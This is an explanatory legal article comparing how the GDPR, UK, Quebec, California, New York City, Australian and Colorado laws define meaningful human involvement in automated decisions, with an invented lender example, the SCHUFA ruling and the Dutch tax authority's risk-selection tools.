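# Legal tests for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

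## Why a human in the process changes the legal position

Banks, employers, welfare offices and border agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. European data protection law forbids organisations from letting software alone make an important decision about someone, unless an exception applies. If a person makes the decision with the software's help, only the ordinary rules on personal data apply. An organisation can therefore change its legal position by putting a human into the process, provided the human's part is substantial enough to count under the law.

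Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The word "solely" sets the threshold for how large the machine's part must be before the rule applies. Other statutes set a lower threshold, and some cover systems that merely influence the result.

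In this area of law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and is responsible for compliance. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan or do a job well. A significant decision is one that has a legal effect, such as denying housing benefit or cancelling a contract, or a similarly serious effect, such as refusing credit.

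Profiling and solely automated decisions overlap but are not the same. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, illustrates the difference with speeding fines in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A fine based purely on speed camera evidence is an automated decision but need not involve profiling. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority tracks the driver's habits over time and bases the amount on them. A bank officer who weighs a credit score before granting a mortgage relies on profiling, but the officer makes the decision.

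### A prohibition, with exceptions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle", which a controller can breach without anyone having complained. The article's word "right" is misleading because it suggests something a person has to claim, a reading the Court rejected. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site.

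The Working Party had reached the same view earlier. It reasoned that if Article 22 merely let people object to automated decisions, the exception for explicit consent would make little sense, since nobody can consent and object to the same processing. An objection would also bring in a human by itself, so the exceptions for contracts and consent would have no effect. A controller therefore has to know, before it issues its first decision, whether its human involvement counts.

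The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

This wording has so far survived an attempt to change it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a proposal that would have weakened Article 22, in the view of the digital rights network EDRi. EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained the proposal. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. The European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, and the text can still change until the institutions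 agree.

### What a controller gains outside Article 22

The largest benefit of involving a human is that it can allow a controller to go ahead with a process it would otherwise have to abandon. The Working Party advises that a controller "should not proceed" if it wants to make high-impact decisions by profiling alone and cannot rely on consent, a contract or a law. It adds that the controller can keep the profiling if it increases human intervention enough that the process is no longer fully automated. Regulators themselves have suggested this route, and there is nothing improper in taking it.

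In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) advised that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows. In automated risk selection, software picks out the people whom officials then examine. The body must also have investigated and countered the risk of discrimination beforehand, and must reassess it periodically.

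A controller outside Article 22 also has less to explain. A controller covered by the article must tell people that automated decision-making is taking place, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. *OQ v Land Hessen* arose partly from a dispute over such information. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA to send her the personal data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions. Her claim to more information depended on whether Article 22 covered the scoring itself.

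Explanation duties may become more demanding in practice. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes an April 2026 draft in which the Dutch authority set out what explanations of fully automated decisions should contain, when people should receive them and how controllers should present them. The Working Party regarded providing the same information as good practice for decisions outside Article 22, but insisted that controllers still give people enough information to make the processing fair.

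Two further restrictions do not apply to decisions outside Article 22. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Outside Article 22, only the GDPR's general limits on sensitive data apply. The controller also does not have to provide the human review that Article 22(3) guarantees.

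Many GDPR obligations still apply when a human is involved in a decision. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis and must meet the GDPR's principles, including fairness, accuracy and data minimisation, and the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance. People keep their rights to correct their data and, in many cases, to object to profiling. The controller may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. The relevant provision covers systematic and extensive evaluations on which significant decisions are "based", without the word "solely", and the Working Party concluded that it also applies to partly automated decisions. The assessment should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, so a controller that relies on a reviewer to avoid Article 22 should already have a written description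 of that reviewer's role.

### Before the decision or after it

A human can appear at two points in this scheme, with quite different legal results.

Human involvement is meaningful when, before a decision takes effect, a person either makes it or examines the system's proposal with real power over the outcome. The decision is then no longer "solely automated". The Working Party illustrated the distinction with two online loan applications. In the first, a human decides whether to lend based on a profile produced by software. In the second, an algorithm decides and the applicant automatically receives the result, with no meaningful human assessment beforehand. Article 22 applies only to the second.

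Under the human-review safeguard, a person reconsiders a solely automated decision at the applicant's request. Where the controller relies on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where the controller relies on an authorising law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include the same rights.

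A refusal issued solely by software remains a solely automated decision even if an employee later reverses it under the safeguard. The controller still needed an exception from the start and owed the applicant information about the logic behind the decision. Only people who use the safeguard get a human review, whereas human involvement before the decision must occur in every case for which the controller claims it.

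The two roles are easy to confuse because the terms for them are similar. The GDPR calls the safeguard "human intervention", but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to design human reviews, uses nearly the same words for involvement before the decision. The authority separates the roles in its opening pages and notes that its advice is also relevant to the safeguard, though not written for it. The ICO, the UK regulator, distinguishes the terms more clearly. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance on the UK's amended version of the GDPR, defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and lists "human intervention" among the safeguards.

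The Working Party asked for much the same qualities in a person who reviews a case before the decision and one who reviews it afterwards. Whoever carries out a review under Article 22(3) needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. The applicant's additions are the main practical difference, because the earlier reviewer often has only the file, while the later one may also have the applicant's account of what went wrong.

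### The test in the 2018 guidelines

Article 22 does not define "solely", but under the Working Party's guidelines (WP251), a controller cannot avoid the prohibition by "fabricating human involvement". They give the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". Approving the system's output without really examining it is called rubber-stamp review, and the decision remains solely automated. A literal reading of "solely" would let a controller escape the prohibition by having an employee click "confirm" on each result.

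Under the positive test, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It should be carried out by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", and that person should consider "all the relevant data". The Working Party used "must" only for the first of these and "should" for the other two, which suggests that the other two describe what meaningful oversight normally looks like. It gave a simpler example elsewhere. If a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before making the final decision, the decision is not solely automated.

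The Working Party adopted a draft in October 2017 and the final text on 6 February 2018. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) led the work, according to DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling*. As Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* describes it, the draft asked the reviewer to consider all the available input and output data, which would have limited the review to what went into the system and what came out. The final text refers instead to "relevant" data, which can include facts that the system never had. The Dutch authority reads the phrase this way and gives information from the person concerned as an example.

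The three sentences do not cover how long a reviewer should spend on a case or how many cases one person can handle. Time can enter the test only indirectly, because a reviewer needs time to read all the relevant data before considering them. The Dutch authority made this point explicit in its 2025 consultation document, which has a separate heading for workload.

The test's legal weight is uncertain. The Working Party was an advisory body and its guidelines are not legislation, although the European Data Protection Board, which replaced it in 2018, has endorsed them. The Court did not apply the test in *OQ v Land Hessen*, because it was undisputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Court treated the "solely" condition as met on that basis. Seven years after the guidelines, the Dutch authority wrote that no one had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and it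 quoted researchers who found the court precedents "scarce".

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day and its system scores all of them. The system approves 700 automatically and proposes to refuse the other 300, which go to a single reviewer. The reviewer has 7.5 hours for them, or 90 seconds a file with no breaks, and overturns 3 of the proposed refusals, an override rate of 1%.

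The 700 approvals are solely automated, whatever the reviewer does with the rest. Article 22(1) can cover welcome decisions as well as unwelcome ones, and a loan agreement changes a person's legal position. The lender therefore probably needs an exception for the approvals too, most obviously necessity for a contract or explicit consent.

If the review is meaningful, all 300 cases fall outside Article 22. The lender then needs a lawful basis and probably an impact assessment, but no exception, and Article 22(3) gives the 297 refused applicants no right to a further review. If the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the refusals, the lender has made 297 solely automated decisions in a day, and each needs an exception. To rely on contractual necessity, the lender would have to show that no less intrusive method would work. The Working Party accepted that volume alone can make human involvement impractical,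 and gave the example of an employer sifting tens of thousands of job applications. That argument would be harder to make for a lender that handles 300 files a day and already pays someone to open each one.

Suppose one refused applicant asks for a human to reconsider, sends in recent payslips, and gets the loan. If the original reviewer merely rubber-stamped the refusals, that applicant has benefited from the human-review safeguard, but the other 296 refusals are still automated.

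Ninety-second reviews and a 1% override rate count against the lender, but they do not settle whether the human involvement is meaningful. A short review may be enough when an application fails one clear criterion, and a reviewer will rarely need to correct a system that is rarely wrong. Other helpful evidence would include whether the reviewer can approve a loan without asking a manager, whether the screen shows the applicant's bank statements or only a score, and why the reviewer made the three reversals.

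## Which threshold applies: from "solely automated" to "materially influence"

The lender's ninety-second reviews matter so much under the GDPR because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Other legislatures have chosen wording under which the same reviews would matter less or not at all. Laws with wider thresholds generally impose lighter duties.

### "Solely" and "exclusively"

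Quebec's private-sector privacy act sets a threshold as narrow as the GDPR's "solely", which has applied since 25 May 2018. Since 22 September 2023, section 12.1 of the act has applied to businesses that use personal information to make a decision based "exclusively" on automated processing. The business must tell the person that the decision was made this way no later than when it communicates the decision. On request, it must also disclose the information it used and the main factors behind the result. It must give the person a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Quebec does not prohibit such decisions, and the section covers minor as well as significant ones. The section does not address token review, so a business whose employee rubber-stamps results could argue that its decisions are not exclusively automated, though a court that looked at the section's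 purpose would probably reject the argument.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have kept the word "solely" but changed the exceptions. Controllers could have relied on contractual necessity even where a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026) objected to the changes to "the necessity test and contractual justification". The lender's rubber-stamped refusals would still have been solely automated, but the lender could have justified them more easily and would have had less reason to make the review genuine. The member states' draft keeps the same threshold and appears to drop the changes to the exceptions.

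### The UK's "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the word "solely" and defined it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision with only a token reviewer therefore counts as solely automated under the statute itself, whereas in the EU that result depends on guidance. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" also means that a later review does not count.

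The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider, among other things, how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling". A bank officer who refuses a loan almost entirely because of a credit score has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who uses the score to check a conclusion drawn from bank statements. But the extent of profiling is not decisive, and Article 22A does not set a proportion above which the officer's involvement stops being meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance gives more detail about the reviewer.

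Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to fill this gap with regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in the cases they describe. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers could decide, for example, that a quick check of a credit score always counts, or that a review by someone who sees only the score never does. A controller's legal position could therefore change even if its process stayed the same. Ministers can also specify which effects are "similarly significant" and add safeguards, though regulations on safeguards may not amend Article 22C, which sets the minimum.

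The UK has also removed the general prohibition on significant decisions made solely by software. A controller may now make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps a prohibition for sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for certain contractual or legally authorised decisions in the substantial public interest. It also prohibits solely automated significant decisions where the controller relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new British ground for using data for purposes such as preventing crime. Most businesses therefore have less to gain from a sham review, because adding a reviewer before the decision now avoids only the four safeguards, not a prohibition.

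The Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. For law enforcement, the test of human involvement is the same, but only adverse effects make a decision significant. An agency may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The definition for the intelligence services is the narrowest discussed here. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so it would avoid that label if an officer could have opened the file but never did.

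### California's definition of human involvement

California's regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy law, apply to technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

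The regulations then say what human involvement requires. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets it out, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The list resembles the Working Party's test, but all of it is binding rather than guidance, and it requires the reviewer to understand the output, which the 2018 guidelines did not spell out. A reviewer who clicks through files without analysing them does not meet the definition. The definition does not limit how much weight the output may carry, so a reviewer who has analysed everything meets it even if they agree with the system 99 times in 100.

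An earlier draft, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also included technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which would have covered many tools that inform a human's decision. One commenter argued to the California Privacy Protection Agency that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European law and meant solely automated decisions. The agency's board adopted the narrower text on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Some commenters still thought it too broad, but the agency disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments.

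JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* describes two of the problems with the final wording. First, if "substantially replace" already means deciding without human involvement, it is unclear what "replace" adds. Second, "replace" might cover only decisions that humans used to make. The rules would then not apply to an online lender that had never employed a loan officer, which the agency almost certainly did not intend.

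The CCPA's duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. A covered business must notify people before using the technology and, with some exceptions, either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Small firms are often exempt because the CCPA applies only above certain levels of revenue or data use. The CCPA also excludes personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, so much consumer lending is exempt regardless of human involvement.

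### Weight in New York City, disclosure in Australia

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. It applies to tools whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules confine this phrase, which sounds much wider than California's wording, to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer in any of these situations must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

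The New York test therefore depends on how much weight the output gets and hardly at all on how well anyone reviews it. The law covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other criterion, even if a recruiter reviews the score diligently. It does not cover a tool if the employer gives equal weight to the score and an interview, even if the interview is casual.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies certain uses of computer programs in decision-making. The duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decision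 that programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision.

Adding a human reviewer can move a decision from one part of that list to another but will rarely remove it. The provision places little burden on the organisation and is of little benefit to a refused borrower. The borrower can find out from the policy that the lender uses software in such decisions, but the provision does not give them an individual explanation or a review.

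### Colorado's change of wording

Colorado has tried two wide thresholds. Its 2024 Act, SB 24-205, regulated AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions are the state's counterpart to significant decisions, in fields such as lending, housing and employment. The "substantial factor" test was easy to meet because the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it, as the legal publisher Mondaq explained when a state working group proposed a replacement.

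The 2024 Act never came into operation. Governor Jared Polis signed its successor, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The test has two parts. The technology's output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" the decision is made. The test excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or route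 information for human review.

Mondaq described the new test as a higher bar than the old one, which is right based on the text. Under the 2024 Act, an output only had to be capable of changing the result, whereas now it has to affect it. The new test is still far easier to meet than California's. The CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was "significantly lower" and asked the attorney general to tighten it by regulation.

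### Two readings of "de minimis"

The Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output can be more than de minimis even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and an output may be de minimis if independent factors "played a significantly larger role". Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed Act, but this time to narrow the law.

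Under both versions, the Department would presume material influence where an output such as a score or recommendation concerns the individual, the decision-maker looks at it before or while deciding, and the decision is consistent with it. The versions differ in how a business can rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, the business can offer evidence that the output did not influence the decision, for example that the decision-maker recorded a view before seeing it, never saw it or decided against it. Under Standard 2, the relevant evidence concerns the quality of the human's work, such as whether someone with the authority and subject knowledge to decide independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome.

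The lender's reviewer sees the proposed refusal first. Suppose they then study the bank statements carefully and agree with it. The lender would struggle under Standard 1 because a proposal that frames the whole review is rarely trivial. It could succeed under Standard 2 if the statements carried much more weight than the score.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports for the US Chamber of Commerce that the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The Chamber welcomed the choice of standard but criticised the presumption for confusing correlation with causation, since it also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the system's conclusion on independent grounds. The lender's figures support this criticism. Its reviewer agrees with the system in 297 of 300 cases, so the presumption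 would apply to 99% of the reviewed files even if every review were exemplary. The criticism is fair but limited, because the business can rebut the presumption and is the party that knows what its reviewer read.

Lenders also want protection for fixed cut-offs. AFSA (2026), a trade body for consumer lenders, noted that Standard 1 accepted a consistently applied grade-point cut-off as rebuttal evidence, while Standard 2 had no such example. It asked for explicit recognition of credit score, bankruptcy and delinquency cut-offs, arguing that the software merely applies a human rule faster. Crenshaw reports that the October draft recognises consistently applied hard cut-offs, but also asks that tools applying preset human criteria fall outside the Act altogether. The argument is persuasive for a rule such as "no applicants under 18" but weaker for a credit score cut-off, because the score may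 itself be the output of an automated system. The CJEU faced a similar problem in the SCHUFA case.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups urged stronger rules, and EPIC testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027.

### Human review after an adverse outcome in Colorado

A business covered by the Colorado Act must give notice that it uses the technology. If the outcome is adverse, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the business must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

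Under the Act, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

In August the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added several requirements for the review. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. Automated technology may not assist with the review. The business would have 45 days to complete the review and respond, and where possible would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. Whether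 a review is commercially reasonable would depend on factors such as the harm, its reversibility, the cost and the size of the business. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable when the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Crenshaw objects that the October version is still more prescriptive than the statute.

One of the August examples requires much less of the reviewer. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, the system refuses, and the shopper requests a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence, unless the credit score counts as that evidence. If the final rules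 keep the example, many refused borrowers will get only a technical check. Someone who can show that the system lacked an important fact would have a stronger claim to having the case reconsidered.

### The pending court challenge

In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 Act. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce that Act over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The new Act repealed the 2024 Act, but its own start date remained uncertain. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the date as 1 January 2027 "unless delayed" by the litigation.

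Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended, but did not make clear whether the suspension extends to the new Act. A business would be unwise to count on a delay, because other evidence suggests that the state still means to apply the Act. The October draft kept the January date, and the Department said in its covering letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted, which suggests that it expects to be able to enforce the Act. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, also treated 1 January as the deadline.

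### What a wider threshold changes

Under a narrow threshold, a human role can end the special duties, so the quality of the review before the decision matters. The controller is the first to judge that quality, and if it concludes that its reviewer is good enough, a refused borrower may receive no notice that would prompt a challenge. Under a wide threshold, the duties usually apply even when a human is involved. The borrower learns about the system and can ask for a review, and the quality of that later review becomes the main issue.

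A narrow threshold gives businesses a reason to employ human reviewers, but unless someone checks, a convincing pretense of review works almost as well. A wide threshold removes most of the incentive to pretend, but it also weakens the incentive for real review. A business has less reason to pay for careful review beforehand if it will owe the same notices and a second review anyway. The Chamber goes further, arguing that Colorado's presumption erases the incentive to have humans review decisions at all. That overstates the point, because businesses have other reasons to catch errors, including the money they lose on bad loans and lost customers.

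Standard 2 would reduce the difference between the two approaches. It is based on authority, subject knowledge and independent analysis, much like California's test, and lets a business with a good reviewer fall outside the Act. The approaches would still differ on the weight given to the automated score. Suppose a recruiter gives a score and an interview equal weight. In California, the tool is outside the rules if the recruiter meets the three conditions. In New York, it is outside them because the score does not outweigh the interview. Colorado's August draft uses nearly the same case, an employer that weights a score equally with its interviewers' scores, to illustrate the disclosure owed to a rejected candidate. Standard 2 would not obviously change this result, since the interview does not play a "significantly larger role".

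The table applies each wording to the invented lender, assuming that the lender falls within each law's general scope. For New York, the 1,000 files are job applications instead, because the city's law does not cover loans.

| Law and threshold | 700 automatic approvals | 300 proposed refusals, properly reviewed | The same 300, rubber-stamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" | Prohibited without an exception | Outside Article 22 | 297 refusals prohibited without an exception |
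| Quebec: "exclusively" | Lender must inform applicants | Outside the section | Probably covered, but the text is silent |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Allowed with safeguards | Outside Articles 22B and 22C | Allowed with safeguards |
| California: "replace or substantially replace" | Covered | Outside if the reviewer meets all three conditions | Covered |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | Covered |
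| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | In the privacy policy | In the privacy policy | In the privacy policy |
| Colorado 2024 (repealed): "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado 2027: "materially influence" | Covered, but normally no adverse outcome | 297 refusals presumed covered; lender can rebut | Covered; 297 applicants can request review |

The last row affects staffing. If one in ten of the 297 refused applicants asked for a review, the lender would have about 30 requests a day. Under the August draft, its only reviewer could not normally take them because that person made the original decisions.

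## Finding the point at which the decision is made

Any threshold for human involvement applies to a decision, so the first task is to identify which step in the process counts as the decision. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score, the score in practice determines the outcome before an employee opens the file, even if an employee signs every refusal. If the law treats the score as the decision, an employee who signs the refusal afterwards has not taken part in it.

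The CJEU reached that result on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. When it refused to tell OQ which factors it had used to calculate her score, she complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

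The Wiesbaden judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision in these circumstances. It split Article 22(1) into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the term broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It treated the second condition as met because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

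The Court looked for automation in the calculation of the score, in which nobody at the bank takes part. The bank employee's later actions mattered only under the third condition, because they showed how much the score affected the applicant. A careful employee can still make a legal difference indirectly, because the score may no longer have a significant effect by itself if the bank regularly reaches its own conclusions.

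The Court placed the decision this early to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not be making an automated decision and so would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank's refusal might still fall under Article 22, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so OQ could have been unable to get an explanation from either company.

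The ruling means that a credit agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the exceptions to the prohibition. The obvious candidate was section 31 of Germany's data protection act, which regulates scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section provided one, since it covers the use of scores and not their calculation.

### How much reliance is enough

The judgment describes the bank's reliance on the score in three ways: the bank "draws strongly" on it, the score plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A bank can fit some of these descriptions and not others. It might give the score more weight than anything else and still lend to one in four people with low scores. Another bank might refuse nearly all of them for reasons other than the score, because people with low scores often have unpaid debts that any loan officer would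 notice.

All of the descriptions fitted the facts the Court had received, so it did not have to choose between them. It set no percentage and did not examine how bank employees worked. Verfassungsblog described it as unclear whether a score can be a decision at all, and noted that the Court settled the point using the referring court's description of what banks do.

The invented lender's reviewer confirms 297 of 300 proposed refusals. If those proposals came from an outside agency's score, a 99% refusal rate would look very much like "almost all cases". But if the reviewer had found independent grounds in each applicant's bank statements, it would be hard to argue that the lender drew strongly on the score. The rate at which a lender follows a score is therefore evidence of reliance, but not proof of it.

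The ruling also makes an agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be a decision when the agency sends it to a bank that relies on it heavily and mere information when it goes to a bank that does not. The agency may not know how heavily each bank relies on the score, and the Court did not say who has to show this. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025) that the Court could answer the question before it only because the bank's practice was known. When a bank's practice is not known, Çapkurt argues, applicants and judges will find it hard to tell whether anyone has breached Article 22.

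It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court was concerned about a situation with "three stakeholders": the applicant, the agency and the bank. A lender that calculates its own scores already has the information a refused applicant would want, which closes part of the gap in legal protection. The lender could still try to escape Article 22 by calling its score preparatory and adding a nominal reviewer, but the rule against rubber-stamp review already covers that. The Dutch government had to address the question anyway, because its tax authority both selects returns for checking and decides how much tax people owe.

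### Dutch tools that choose whom to check

The Dutch tax authority and benefits office receive far more returns and claims than their staff can examine. Software applies selection rules, sends some cases to an official and processes the rest automatically. The law firm Pels Rijcken, which acts as the Dutch state advocate, gave examples of these rules in an opinion for the finance ministry, *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024). Some pick out returns with high deductions relative to income, or a first claim for mortgage interest. Another uses past corrections, fines, payment behaviour, a post office box address or the number of people registered at one address. According to the opinion, the tax authority runs a second automated selection if the rules pick more returns than its officials can handle.

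According to Çapkurt's summary, the state advocate concluded in March 2024 that choosing someone for closer checks on the basis of profiling is probably a solely automated decision with a significant effect. If so, the official who examines the return gets involved only after the decision has been made, as the bank employee did in SCHUFA. The state advocate presented this conclusion as an estimate because the courts had not yet settled the meaning of Article 22's open terms, according to Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*.

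The opinion caused alarm in the cabinet. Dutch law contains a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. Public bodies needed a specific law to make those decisions, and Çapkurt notes that no sector had one. Pels Rijcken had warned that the opinion's conclusions could not simply be transferred to other cases, but its reasoning threatened risk selection throughout the government.

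The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave a more permissive answer that October in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that selection is a decision, because any choice by a system counts as one if it has consequences for an individual. But it disagreed about the effect, saying that people are not normally affected significantly by having to answer questions, waiting longer for a tax assessment, undergoing an ordinary check or facing a greater chance that an official will discover a mistake.

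The authority did identify circumstances in which selection alone could have a significant effect, such as an unannounced home visit triggered by the software alone, full checks of the same person year after year, or a risk label that the organisation automatically stores or shares for other purposes. Such selection needs a specific law unless an official meaningfully intervenes before the consequences follow.

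The authority then traced what happens to a tax return on each path. If the software does not select a return, it issues the tax assessment without any human involvement, so the assessment is a solely automated decision with legal effect. The authority still considered it lawful under the general exception, because the amount depends on figures supplied by the taxpayer, an employer or a bank, and the profiling does not change it. If the software does select a return, an official must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of this taxpayer. For example, if the software picked a return because people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes, the official has to find out whether this buyer made one. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know how the selection rule works.

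Çapkurt objected to that last condition, arguing that Article 22 does not require the person who receives a score to have any particular knowledge. She said the authority should have asked how far the score determined what the official did. She is right about the wording, but an official who does not know why the software flagged a case can hardly judge whether the flag was justified. Her own example, the benefits office's risk model used until 2020, supports the authority. Officials knew that the claims they received were high-risk but not why, and some told investigators that they may have searched especially carefully for evidence to confirm the score.

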